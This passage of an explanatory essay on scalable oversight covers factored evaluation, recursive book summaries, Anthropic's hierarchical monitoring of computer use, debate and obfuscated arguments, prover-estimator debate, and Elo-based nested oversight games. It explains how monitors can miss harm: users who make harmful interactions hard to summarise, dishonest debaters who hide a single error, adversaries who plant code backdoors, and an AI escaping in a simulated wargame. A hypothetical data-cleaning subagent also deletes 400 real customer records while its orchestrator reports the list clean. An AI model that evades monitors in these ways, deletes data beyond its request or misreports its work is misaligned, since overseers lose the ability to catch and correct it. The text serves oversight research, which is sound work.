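Ought concluded that judges who see one step at a time can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It couldn't say whether two layers were better than one. It expected larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words to help, and hoped eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) shared the results with other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, later commented there that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he couldn't find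 the promised follow-up.

### Summaries of summaries of books

OpenAI tried splitting on a larger scale with a task that divides more easily. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. Christiano was one of the team's two managers. The model's context window held only 2,048 tokens, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

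A program first cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 longer summaries. Further rounds combined up to eight at a time until one remained, with a limit of 384 tokens. A typical book needed four rounds. The final summary was about 0.3% as long as the book, and it included a detail only if the model had kept that detail in all four rounds.

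Splitting the book into passages made human feedback practical. A person needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary, but about two minutes to compare two summaries of a single passage. At higher levels, people compared summaries of summaries without needing to read the book.

This shortcut could let errors go unnoticed, because people judged each summary only against the text the model had just received. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model received only the passage and wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage". A person rating the higher-level summary built from this one would see a marriage proposal in the input and mark its inclusion as accurate.

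Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which were in its training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 15% of the best model's summaries got a 5 and over 5% got a 6. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's summaries scored much lower than the human ones.

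The whole-book summaries also scored well below the individual parts, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that built up at each level. The model often confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like lists of events. Resentment that grew slowly between two characters could disappear, because no single sign of it was important enough to include in a chapter summary.

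More training at the upper levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the opening part of each tree did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues weren't sure why, but one possible cause is that people agreed less about which summary was better when the lower-level summaries they worked from were incoherent. If so, the human judgements were least reliable near the top, where they were most needed.

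The tree did make mistakes easier to trace. A reader who doubted a fact in the final summary could often follow it down through the levels to the original passage.

### What longer context windows changed

The book experiment's summarising method is now mainly of historical interest, because a current model can read a whole novel at once. With the full text, it would identify that the man in *Pride and Prejudice* wants to dance, and it can detect a theme that develops over 20 chapters, though models still miss things in long texts.

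Longer context windows don't help the person, who still needs 12 hours to read the book. Someone checking a summary from a long-context model may even be worse off than Wu's raters, because they have no intermediate summaries to trace a doubtful fact through. Developers can ask the model for page references, but then they have to check that the references support the summary.

Models also now produce far more text than a novel contains. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described how Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A single interaction could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, so the monitoring model could read only one interaction at a time. But some misuse shows up only across many interactions. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone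 testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

Anthropic's solution was to summarise twice. A model first reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens that describe what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from the same user, then fit into one context window, and a model writes a report on the overall pattern. The report classifies how harmful the activity seems and cites typical interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the activity looks like a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

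The system could flag harms that nobody had listed in advance, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the lower-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. The upper-level reports were harder to evaluate because they draw broader conclusions. Sumers and colleagues call them "highly reliable" in practice but give no comparable percentage.

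### What a summary of summaries can hide

Suppose a user has 300 interactions and six of the summaries (2%) leave out something important. If the user runs a click farm, the other 294 summaries still show the pattern. If the user did one terrible thing, its summary might be among the six, and the report would then miss it. The chance of this is 2% if harmful interactions are as easy to summarise as others, but a user who wants to hide something will try to make them harder to summarise. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret to make hiding harmful interactions more difficult.

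Summaries can also omit harm that is spread thinly, like the resentment in the novels. If an agent looked up one customer's address in each of 300 sessions, the report might not mention it, because each lookup seems too minor to include. A summariser would probably include the lookups if its instructions named them, so the method is weakest against patterns nobody thought to ask about.

The human check mainly catches false alarms. When a report looks suspicious, reviewers open the original interactions, and they draw their random sample from the same user. If a report wrongly makes a user look harmless, nobody has a reason to look further. Reading a few interactions from users with clean reports would help estimate how often this happens, though Anthropic notes that reviewing unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns.

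A developer could use the same method to monitor a delegation tree. A separate model could summarise each of 155 transcripts and then write one report on the whole run. This would be better than relying on the root agent's account, because the separate model would read what each subagent did, not only what it reported. But the developer would still be reading a summary of summaries. The report would probably show that many subagents were struggling with the same test, but it might not show that one of them had opened the live customer database.

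### An argument with one error in 100 steps

If an overseer can't read everything, an opponent with a reason to find mistakes might show where to look. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) builds on this idea with a method in which two AI agents debate and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the versions that split arguments, one agent picks the weakest step in the other's argument, the debate moves to that step, and the judge eventually has to settle only one small point.

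Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics problems, with judges who were careful reasoners but not good at physics. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose an agent argues that the new billing program charges the right tax, with one step for each of 100 tax rules, and one step is wrong. An honest opponent has compared the yearly totals and knows that there is an error, but not where. The judge has time to check five steps. Since the opponent can only guess which five to check, the chance of finding the error is 5%.

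The judge also learns very little when the argument passes those checks. The last column of the table is for a judge who initially thought the argument was equally likely to have no errors or exactly one.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the error if there is one | Chance of finding at least one if there are ten | Chance that there is one error, if all the checked steps were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
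| 5 | 5% | 42% | 49% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% | 44% |
| 50 | 50% | More than 99.9% | 33% |
| 90 | 90% | More than 99.9% | 9% |

Spot checks work well when an argument has many errors, but if it has only one, the judge has to check nearly everything, so the debate saves no work.

Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true). The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, using new statements. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and only one is false. An opponent who can't work out whether A is true doesn't know which half of the argument to attack.

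Honest arguments are often long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusted all such arguments would distrust many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of some honest arguments about physics and had about 30 steps, some of which the judge needed to believe with at least 99% confidence. They also point out that experts are often right to be confident for reasons they can't spell out to a layperson, such as long experience with similar problems.

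Iterated amplification has the same weakness. If a person splits a question into parts and the model can't answer some of them, the final answer may be wrong, and nobody can tell whether the breakdown is sound without working through every part. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a split argument only if it is small enough to check or would take many errors to overturn. They thought neither kind of argument could justify many important decisions. Their evidence comes from a small group of debaters, though, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors.

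### Making the other side find the mistake

One response is to stop splitting the argument. A 2024 protocol requires the debater to write out the full argument in terms a person can judge, so an honest opponent can search all of it for mistakes. This works only for arguments short enough to write in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but changes who has to find the mistake.

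One agent, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to say which one is wrong. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction and loses points if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the estimator's error. The estimator gets the opposite score.

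In the billing example, the estimator can say that each of the 100 steps is 99% likely to be correct and that exactly one is wrong. Suppose the prover picks a step and says 99% is too low. If it knows no better than the estimator where the error is, it will be right 99 times in 100 and gain 0.01 each time. It will be wrong once and lose 0.99. Its average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The dishonest prover therefore can't profit from an error that neither it nor the estimator can locate. The estimator can still mark the overall conclusion as false, because its estimates allow for one wrong step.

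An honest prover with 100 correct steps has a harder time. The estimator can give the same estimates, and the prover then gains only 0.01 by correctly calling one of them too low. The method therefore works best for arguments that don't depend on every part being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability

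ρ × ε

of being wrong. A lower ρ means a sturdier argument.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if ten of the 40 are wrong. If ten are always wrong, and each of the 40 is equally likely to be among them, each has a 25% chance of error and the conclusion is certain to fail. Dividing the conclusion's 100% chance of error by each study's 25% gives a ρ of 4. Now suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, and exactly one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, is always wrong. Each subclaim has only a 10% chance of error, but the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 10.

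The honest prover's guaranteed average score is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split. With two splits, that is 1/64 if ρ is 4 and 1/1,000 if ρ is 10. A smaller score is harder to distinguish from the small gains a dishonest prover might still make. By the paper's formula, the estimator may need about 240 times as much computation to rule out those gains when ρ is 10 as when ρ is 4.

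### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem shows that a dishonest prover gains little on average, even if its argument is fragile, and that the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. It also shows that an honest prover wins if it can find at least one sturdy way to split the argument and can answer every subclaim in that split. Otherwise, the method rejects a true claim, which makes it less useful but is safer than accepting a false one.

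The work of estimating also grows quickly with the number of subclaims in each split. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten, so in practice each split could have only a few subclaims. The theorem also assumes that the person gives the right answer at the end, and that training teaches both agents to play the game well. Ought's judges would not meet the first condition, because they disagreed about single steps of a film review.

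The theorem in the original version was wrong because of how it defined stability, the property that ρ measures. Three of the paper's six authors found and repaired the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. The new definition is based on how likely each subclaim is to be wrong on its own, whereas the old one used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims. The result remains theoretical, and the paper recommends testing it with trained models.

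For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover should supply many overlapping tests. The estimator might doubt any one of them but still accept that together they make a serious fault unlikely. This could work for the claim that the new billing program's invoices match the old ones. It is less promising for the claim that no agent opened the live customer database, because a single exception would make that claim false.

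### Which failures perfect workers would avoid

Some failures in these experiments came from the workers' mistakes, and better models or several independent judges could reduce them. If every participant had been perfectly careful, but had still seen only their own part, Ought's judges would have agreed about what the evidence supported and noticed that nothing in the argument about China showed the reviewer was glad about the politics. Many of the true claims that Ought's method rejected would have passed, since the experts had made mistakes in writing eight of the 12 arguments Ought examined. The book model would not have confused characters whom the passage clearly identified.

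The activists would still have looked like high-school students, because the judges didn't have the passages that showed otherwise. A perfect summariser of *Pride and Prejudice* would have had no information about the dance either, although it could have written that the meaning of "her hand" was unclear. OpenAI had asked its human writers to mark such doubts in square brackets. To resolve the doubt, someone higher in the tree would have to be able to send a question back down or look at the chapter.

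Even perfect workers would have to leave things out. A 128-token summary can't preserve every detail of a 600-token passage, and someone who reads only chapter 2 of a mystery can't tell that a broken clock will matter in chapter 30. A higher limit preserves more detail but gives the next person more to read.

Obfuscated arguments also remain a problem, because even a careful opponent lacks the computing power to find the error. For example, an opponent can quickly prove that a very large number has factors without being able to find them. If the dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below a certain point and none above it, the opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. Only a worker with unlimited time could be sure of finding the error.

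The bug that remained after 41 programmers had worked on the program is harder to classify. A better programmer might have found it in ten minutes, or finding it might have required more time to understand the whole program. Repeating the relay with current coding models on new problems, and varying how much each one can read, would help show which explanation is right.

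## Nested scalable oversight: a model of overseers in a chain

Developers could give a whole judgement to a model they already trust, instead of splitting it into parts small enough for a person. That model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight. It builds on proposals such as iterated amplification.

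Most earlier arguments that such chains would work were qualitative. Engels and colleagues wanted to estimate how often the chains would fail, as engineers do for other dangerous technologies. They cite US limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

The model treats oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary, usually a more capable model that is trying to get something past the overseer. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. If the overseer's rating is O and the adversary's is A, the overseer wins with probability

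1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

If the adversary is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%, of games. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24%, and one equal to the adversary wins half.

Each of these ratings measures a model's skill at one game in one role, either overseer or adversary. To predict how stronger models would do, Engels and colleagues relate skill at each game to general capability. They measure general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

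They expect the relation between a model's capability and its skill at the game to have three parts. Skill stays flat while the model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line as capability grows. It becomes flat again once the model plays as well as the game allows, just as extra intelligence doesn't help someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game, for which models wrote programs that played one another.

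A 400-point lead in general capability can therefore add more or less than 400 points in a particular game. It adds no advantage if the adversary's skill at that game has stopped rising with general capability.

### Four games

In Mafia, five villagers (the overseers) try to identify the secret Mafia member, who eliminates a villager each night. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who cannot see the source text picks an answer.

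In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a fault in a working program. The program must still pass its tests but fail on an input the adversary chose, and the overseer has to notice that something is wrong. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

| Game | Overseer's skill as capability rises | Adversary's skill as capability rises | Oversight succeeds at a general gap of 400 |
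|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Starts higher but rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins.

The steep line in the Backdoor Code result is less alarming than it looks. Stronger adversaries won more often because they wrote working faults more often, not because they hid them better. The line may therefore flatten once models can nearly always write a working fault.

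All four success rates are extrapolations, since the strongest model in the experiments, a version of GPT-4o with a general rating of 1377, was only 274 points above the weakest, at 1103. The researchers also assume that developers use the best number of oversight steps for each game. In a plain-language summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they write that success quickly falls towards zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, although the paper shows Debate levelling off near 50%.

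### Dividing the gap into steps

Suppose developers trust a model with a general rating of 1,000 and want to oversee one rated 1,800. With two steps, the trusted model oversees a model rated 1,400, which oversees the one rated 1,800. With four steps, each model oversees one that is 200 points stronger.

Suppose also that each point of general capability adds a point of skill for both players, and that when two models are equally capable, the one playing overseer has a game rating 400 points higher. We can call this gap the overseer's head start.

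With two steps, the adversary's 400-point lead in capability cancels the overseer's head start, so each overseer has a 50% chance of winning. Both steps must succeed, because a model that gets past its overseer becomes the next overseer. The chain therefore succeeds 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the time. With four steps, each overseer is 200 points ahead in the game and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 0.76^4, or 33%, of the time.

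For a total gap D, a head start h and n steps, the chain succeeds with probability

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400))]^n

The table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Gap per step | No head start | Head start of 400 | Head start of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |
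| 20 | 40 | Less than 0.001% | 9.3% | 78% |

Extra steps make each game easier for the overseer but add games that the overseers can lose. With a head start of 400, four steps are best. An overseer with that head start still loses one game in 11 to an equally capable adversary, so a long chain of tiny steps fails often.

Engels and colleagues calculate the chance of success for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and choose the number with the highest chance. They also prove that, when skill rises equally fast on both sides, one step is always best without a head start, and that the best number approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points, when the head start is very large.

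When overseers' skill rises faster than adversaries', as in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a range of gaps, but one step is best again for larger gaps. Overseers start with an advantage in this game, but adversaries' skill rises faster and eventually overtakes theirs.

Even a reliable chain becomes risky if developers have to repeat it for each new generation of models. If every chain has a 1% chance of failing and any failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure drops to half after 69 chains.

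These calculations assume that the steps are independent and that a win in one game is enough to make the stronger model trustworthy. Engels and colleagues tested only single games, not a chain of them, and they acknowledge that mistakes in one step could make later mistakes more or less likely. They also had to instruct the adversaries to deceive, and a model with its own reasons for deceiving might behave differently.

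### How a chain differs from a delegation tree

Each overseer in the chain supervises a more capable model. In a delegation tree, the links run from an orchestrator to its subagents, and every layer may use the same model, as happens by default when Claude Code's subagents delegate. Copies of a model have the same general capability, so there is no capability gap for another layer to divide, and the layer only adds a link that can fail.

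If there is a large gap in the billing migration, it is between the developer and the root agent, and starting more subagents doesn't narrow it. But the developer can gain an advantage by choosing a check that is hard to fool. A script that compares old and new invoices gives a large advantage, because the agents would have to produce matching invoices to pass.

Multiplying the risks also works for a chain of agents, but only roughly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same compounding formula as the handoff estimates, but treats the result as a coarse upper limit because later agents can repair some earlier mistakes. It also warns that models from the same family often share biases.

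Shared errors can help or hurt, depending on how the developer arranges the agents. If four overseers in a row each succeed 76% of the time but always fail on the same cases, the chain succeeds 76% of the time, compared with 33% if their failures were independent. But when several reviewers check the same work, shared errors make the extra reviews less useful, just as they weaken a vote among copies of one model.

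*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A developer who asks a copy of the translator to review the translator's work therefore probably gets less protection than one would expect from the number of reviewers.

### Does a more capable model make a better overseer?

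Tests from 2026 cast some doubt on the assumption that generally more capable models are better overseers. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, had nine models monitor an assistant that served many customers. Each monitor read one conversation and decided whether the assistant had revealed another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind of data, such as a blood group given as a delivery address.

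A 20-line program caught every such case. The models averaged 60.9%, against 50% for guessing. Xu detected no tendency for more capable models to do better, though a sample of nine could have revealed only a strong one. When Xu told the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, so this instruction made up for most of what they had missed.

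In the hardest version, the leaked value looked just like one of the customer's own. No monitor, however capable, can do better than guess in that case, because the conversation contains no evidence either way. Xu reran the request with the other customers' data changed and gave the monitor a rule for comparing the two answers, which raised accuracy to 90%. For this kind of error, a second run would help a developer more than a stronger overseer would.

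Studies of debate have also found conditions that a single capability rating doesn't capture. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and defended an answer, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no clear effect in the other two.

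The judge's ability to solve the problems didn't predict which pairs would benefit. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. After adding a test on mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reported that debate helps only if the judge is above a capability threshold. This resembles the lower flat part of the curve that Engels and colleagues proposed.

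The first overseer in a chain would be a person, and people may respond to debate differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people and several AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from one expert model that argued for a single answer didn't help.

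Results for the AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve. Still, nested oversight depends on an AI judge at every link after the first. The human result for the first link isn't strong either, and the whole chain can't succeed more often than that link does.

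An overseer can also detect a problem without preventing the harm. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one agent tried to sell another a used car while hiding a transmission fault that would cost about $6,000 to repair. A small monitoring model read the seller's reasoning and warned the buyer. Buyers walked away more often with the warnings, but less capable buyers often still accepted a bad deal. To represent this, the games in Engels and colleagues' study would need a further step in which the overseer has to use what it has found.

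There is little experience from real systems to settle these questions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### Spreading a fixed amount of checking

A developer with a delegation tree may have 155 subagents and time to check only some of their work, which is a different problem from choosing the length of a chain. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes a mathematical rule for systems in which agents do the work and reviewers correct part of it.

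Let s be the share of tasks of one kind that an agent gets right before any correction, and let a be the amount of that work to delegate under review. The useful output is a × s. Azevedo sets the cost of oversight at

a² / √(s(1 − s))

The square makes it expensive to concentrate all the work in one place. Minimising the total cost for a required output gives

a = k × s × √(s(1 − s))

where k depends on how much output the developer needs. A separate cap, based on the agent's record, can lower the result. Without the cap, the amount is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time.

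| Share the agent gets right | Work to delegate, compared with the maximum |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 30% |

Azevedo argues that reviewers gain little from checking very weak work, because most of it needs redoing, or very strong work, because they rarely find an error. That is a reasonable guide to where reviewers should spend their time, but the formula allocates the agents' work instead. It assigns an agent that is right 99% of the time less than a third as much work as one that is right 75% of the time. Few developers would want this result, which follows from choosing a cost formula in which the cost of oversight becomes very high as s approaches 1.

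More practically, the paper advises reviewers to work where a correction would most improve the final result, which is often near the top of the tree. In the billing migration, correcting the translator's instructions before it starts the tax and discount subagents keeps a mistake from reaching either one. If the developer waits until the parts are recombined, they may have to fix the same mistake twice.

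Azevedo also calculates the smallest share of the work that reviewers must check. If they catch a share c of the errors they see and the target quality is q, that share is

(q − s) / ((1 − s) × c)

Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors. To raise accuracy to 80%, they must check 0.25/(0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%, of the work. If they caught only 50% of errors, checking everything would raise accuracy to 77.5%, still short of the target. At the 13.6% detection rate of the testers who approved commands in Anthropic's study, checking everything would raise it to only 61%.

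The formula assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors however much they check, which approval fatigue makes unlikely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people too many decisions can make a system less safe. Suppose people who review half the work catch 65% of the errors in that half, but people who review all of it catch only 30%. Reviewing everything would double the number of reviews and reduce the share of all errors caught from 32.5% to 30%. An attacker could exploit this by flooding reviewers with requests, which is why the paper recommends limiting how many reach them.

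### How correction hides errors

Good reviewers can make a weak agent look reliable. Azevedo calls this masking, and measures it by dividing the success rate after correction by the rate before it. In the main example, an agent's record shows that it gets 66.7% of tasks right, and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The delivered success rate is

0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90

The ratio is 0.90/0.667, or 1.35. A developer who saw only the delivered work might conclude that the agent needs less supervision and remove the reviewer responsible for much of the quality.

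The example somewhat exaggerates the effect. The agent's true success rate is 80%, but its recorded rate is 66.7% because old evidence in the model fades towards a score of zero. With the true rate, quality after correction would be 94% and the ratio about 1.2.

Masking increases with depth in Azevedo's simulations. Each layer receives imperfect work from the one before, so its success rate falls, and the reviewers then repair part of the damage. In a simulated chain of five layers, the ratio rose from 1.77 in the first layer to 2.20 in the last. Azevedo multiplies the five ratios to get 38.7, but this doesn't mean the system looks 38.7 times as good as it is. The figures for separate layers are easier to interpret.

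The evidence for both the allocation rule and the account of masking comes from simulations that share their assumptions, plus one partly reconstructed software project. The simulated agents never adapt to the reviewers, every result is either right or wrong, and the main experiments don't compare the rule with strong existing methods for allocating checks. The experiments show that the formulas agree with the simulator, but they don't show that developers would catch more errors by using them.

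A developer can measure masking under any allocation rule. In the billing migration, the developer could save the translator's first version of each file before the tester or anyone else corrects it, then run the invoice comparison on both the first and corrected versions. If the first versions fail often and the corrected ones pass, the developer knows that the translator still needs close review, which the corrected files alone would not show.

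## Who answers for an agent's agent

Checking more of the agents' work reduces errors, but when an error gets through, somebody still has to repair the damage and pay for it. Deciding who that should be is hardest when the agents belong to different companies.

Suppose an employee of a shop with 50,000 customer records tells the shop's agent to have duplicates merged without deleting any customers. The agent hires a supplier's data-cleaning agent and asks it to remove duplicate customers. The supplier's agent starts a subagent, which deletes 3,000 records, including 400 that belonged to separate people, such as parents and children who share a name and address. The supplier's agent reports that the list is clean, and the employee learns of the mistake when customers complain.

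Each agent below the top one did roughly what the agent above it had asked. The employee's condition disappeared at the first handoff, and the subagent could rely only on its orchestrator's message.

### Why the employee couldn't audit the subagent

The employee didn't know that the subagent existed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect a user to audit an agent many steps down a chain. It proposes a framework for how agents should hand work to one another.

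One obstacle is that the company has a contract with the supplier but not with anyone the supplier uses. The supplier may also want to hide its methods or its own suppliers from clients, and the two companies may monitor their agents differently. Unlike a developer who uses Claude Code, the employee can't open the subagent's transcript unless the contract provides for it.

In the framework, each party is responsible under its contract for all the work it agreed to do, including any part it subcontracts. The shop holds the supplier liable for the whole job, and the supplier then tries to recover its loss from anyone it hired.

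Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question more of the requests they receive. Agents now tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a firm safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain unchallenged. Under their proposal, the supplier's agent might have asked whether "remove" meant "delete". The paper reports no experiments, so the only way to judge its mechanisms for now is to apply them to cases like this one.

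### What a signed report is worth

An attestation is a signed statement by one agent about the work of an agent below it. The supplier's agent checks the subagent's work, writes a short report, signs it with a cryptographic key and sends it up with the results. The paper's sample report contains a quality score of 0.87 and the amount of computing used. The company's agent checks the signature but not the subagent. It relies on the supplier's agent as an overseer, perhaps because an independent body has certified that agent's checks.

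The signature proves who sent the report and that nobody has altered it since, but the report can still be wrong. If the supplier's agent also treats a matching name and address as proof of a duplicate, it will sign the report without detecting the error.

Suppose 5% of such jobs contain a serious error, and the supplier's agent signs every job except the bad ones it catches. The value of its signature then depends on how many bad jobs it catches.

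| Bad jobs the signer catches | Bad jobs among those it signs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

An agent that usually catches 95% of errors may catch none of a kind it makes itself, and the top row applies to those errors. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) cites work showing that choosing agents by quality fails badly when nobody can verify what they report about themselves.

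A client can trust an attestation more than the agent that signed it if the attestation includes evidence the client can check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the client specify this evidence, such as a signed test log from a named checking program, in advance, and that an agent unable to supply it decline the job. The shop could have required the number of records before and after, and a copy of every record removed. The fall from 50,000 to 47,000 would have revealed the deletions, and the shop could have compared some of the removed records with its order history.

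The framework also backs the signature with a bond, which the agent deposits and can lose if the client successfully disputes the work. In the paper's sample bid, an agent offers to do a job for about $5 with a bond of 50 cents. Suppose a careful check costs the supplier 20 cents, and skipping it would forfeit the bond on one job in 20. Skipping the check would then cost an average of 2.5 cents per job, so the supplier would save money by not checking. Checking would be cheaper only if the bond exceeded $4, about 80% of the job's price.

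The supplier also has its reputation to protect, though the paper notes that an agent could build a good one by accepting only easy jobs. Under the proposed scheme, a job counts as successful unless the client challenges it within an agreed period. If the shop's customers complained after that period, the supplier would keep its bond and suffer only in reputation.

### Permissions that shrink on the way down

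Permission narrowing could have saved the records even if no one had noticed the misunderstanding. In the framework, each agent in the chain can add restrictions to the permission it received but can't remove any.

The company's agent could have allowed the supplier's agent to read names and addresses and mark suspected duplicates, but not to delete anything. The supplier's agent then couldn't have given its subagent permission to delete records, so the subagent's attempt to delete one would have failed, whatever its instructions were.

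This is harder if the supplier has to finish the job, because merging two records usually means removing one. A permission to delete duplicates doesn't prevent the supplier from mistaking a father and son for the same customer. The shop could limit the damage by allowing only 100 deletions before the supplier has to ask for a new permission. At the error rate in the example, it would lose about 13 customers' records instead of 400, if someone checked the results before renewing the permission.

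Whoever sets the permission also has to know what the task requires. Tomašev and colleagues accept that an agent may be able to do a job but not judge which other agents to trust with it. They suggest that the agent consult an outside checker before handing over access. Existing software doesn't always support fine restrictions either. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives an agent full use of a tool and has no built-in way to restrict it to read-only access. The shop would have to build that limit into the tool or the database.

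### Splitting the job until someone can check each part

Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which an agent delegates a task only if the result can be verified precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until the available checks, such as automated tests, cover every part.

"Remove duplicate customers" is too vague to delegate as it stands. The company's agent could split it into finding similar records, deciding whether each pair describes one person, and merging the confirmed pairs. A program can check that the search found every pair with the same name and address, and that no order or payment went missing in the merge.

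The difficult part is deciding about each pair. If the database contains no birth dates or other distinguishing facts, splitting the decision into smaller ones won't produce them, and somebody will have to ask the customers. The framework lets an agent assign such parts to people. Further splitting also adds handoffs, and the tree could become unmanageably large, as in Ought's experiments.

The check must also come before any action that nobody can undo. An inspection of the finished list might have found the missing customers, but only after the subagent had deleted them. The subagent should first produce a list of proposed deletions, and a separate step should carry them out after the check.

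### Accepting liability or going back to the person

Tomašev and colleagues want strict "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database. At these points, agreed in advance, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the delegation chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the user for fresh authority.

An agent has no money, so a company has to cover any liability the agent accepts. If the supplier covers it, the shop can claim for the 400 records without finding out which subagent deleted them, and the supplier has a reason to supervise its subagents better. But a payment doesn't restore the records, and a small supplier may not be able to pay.

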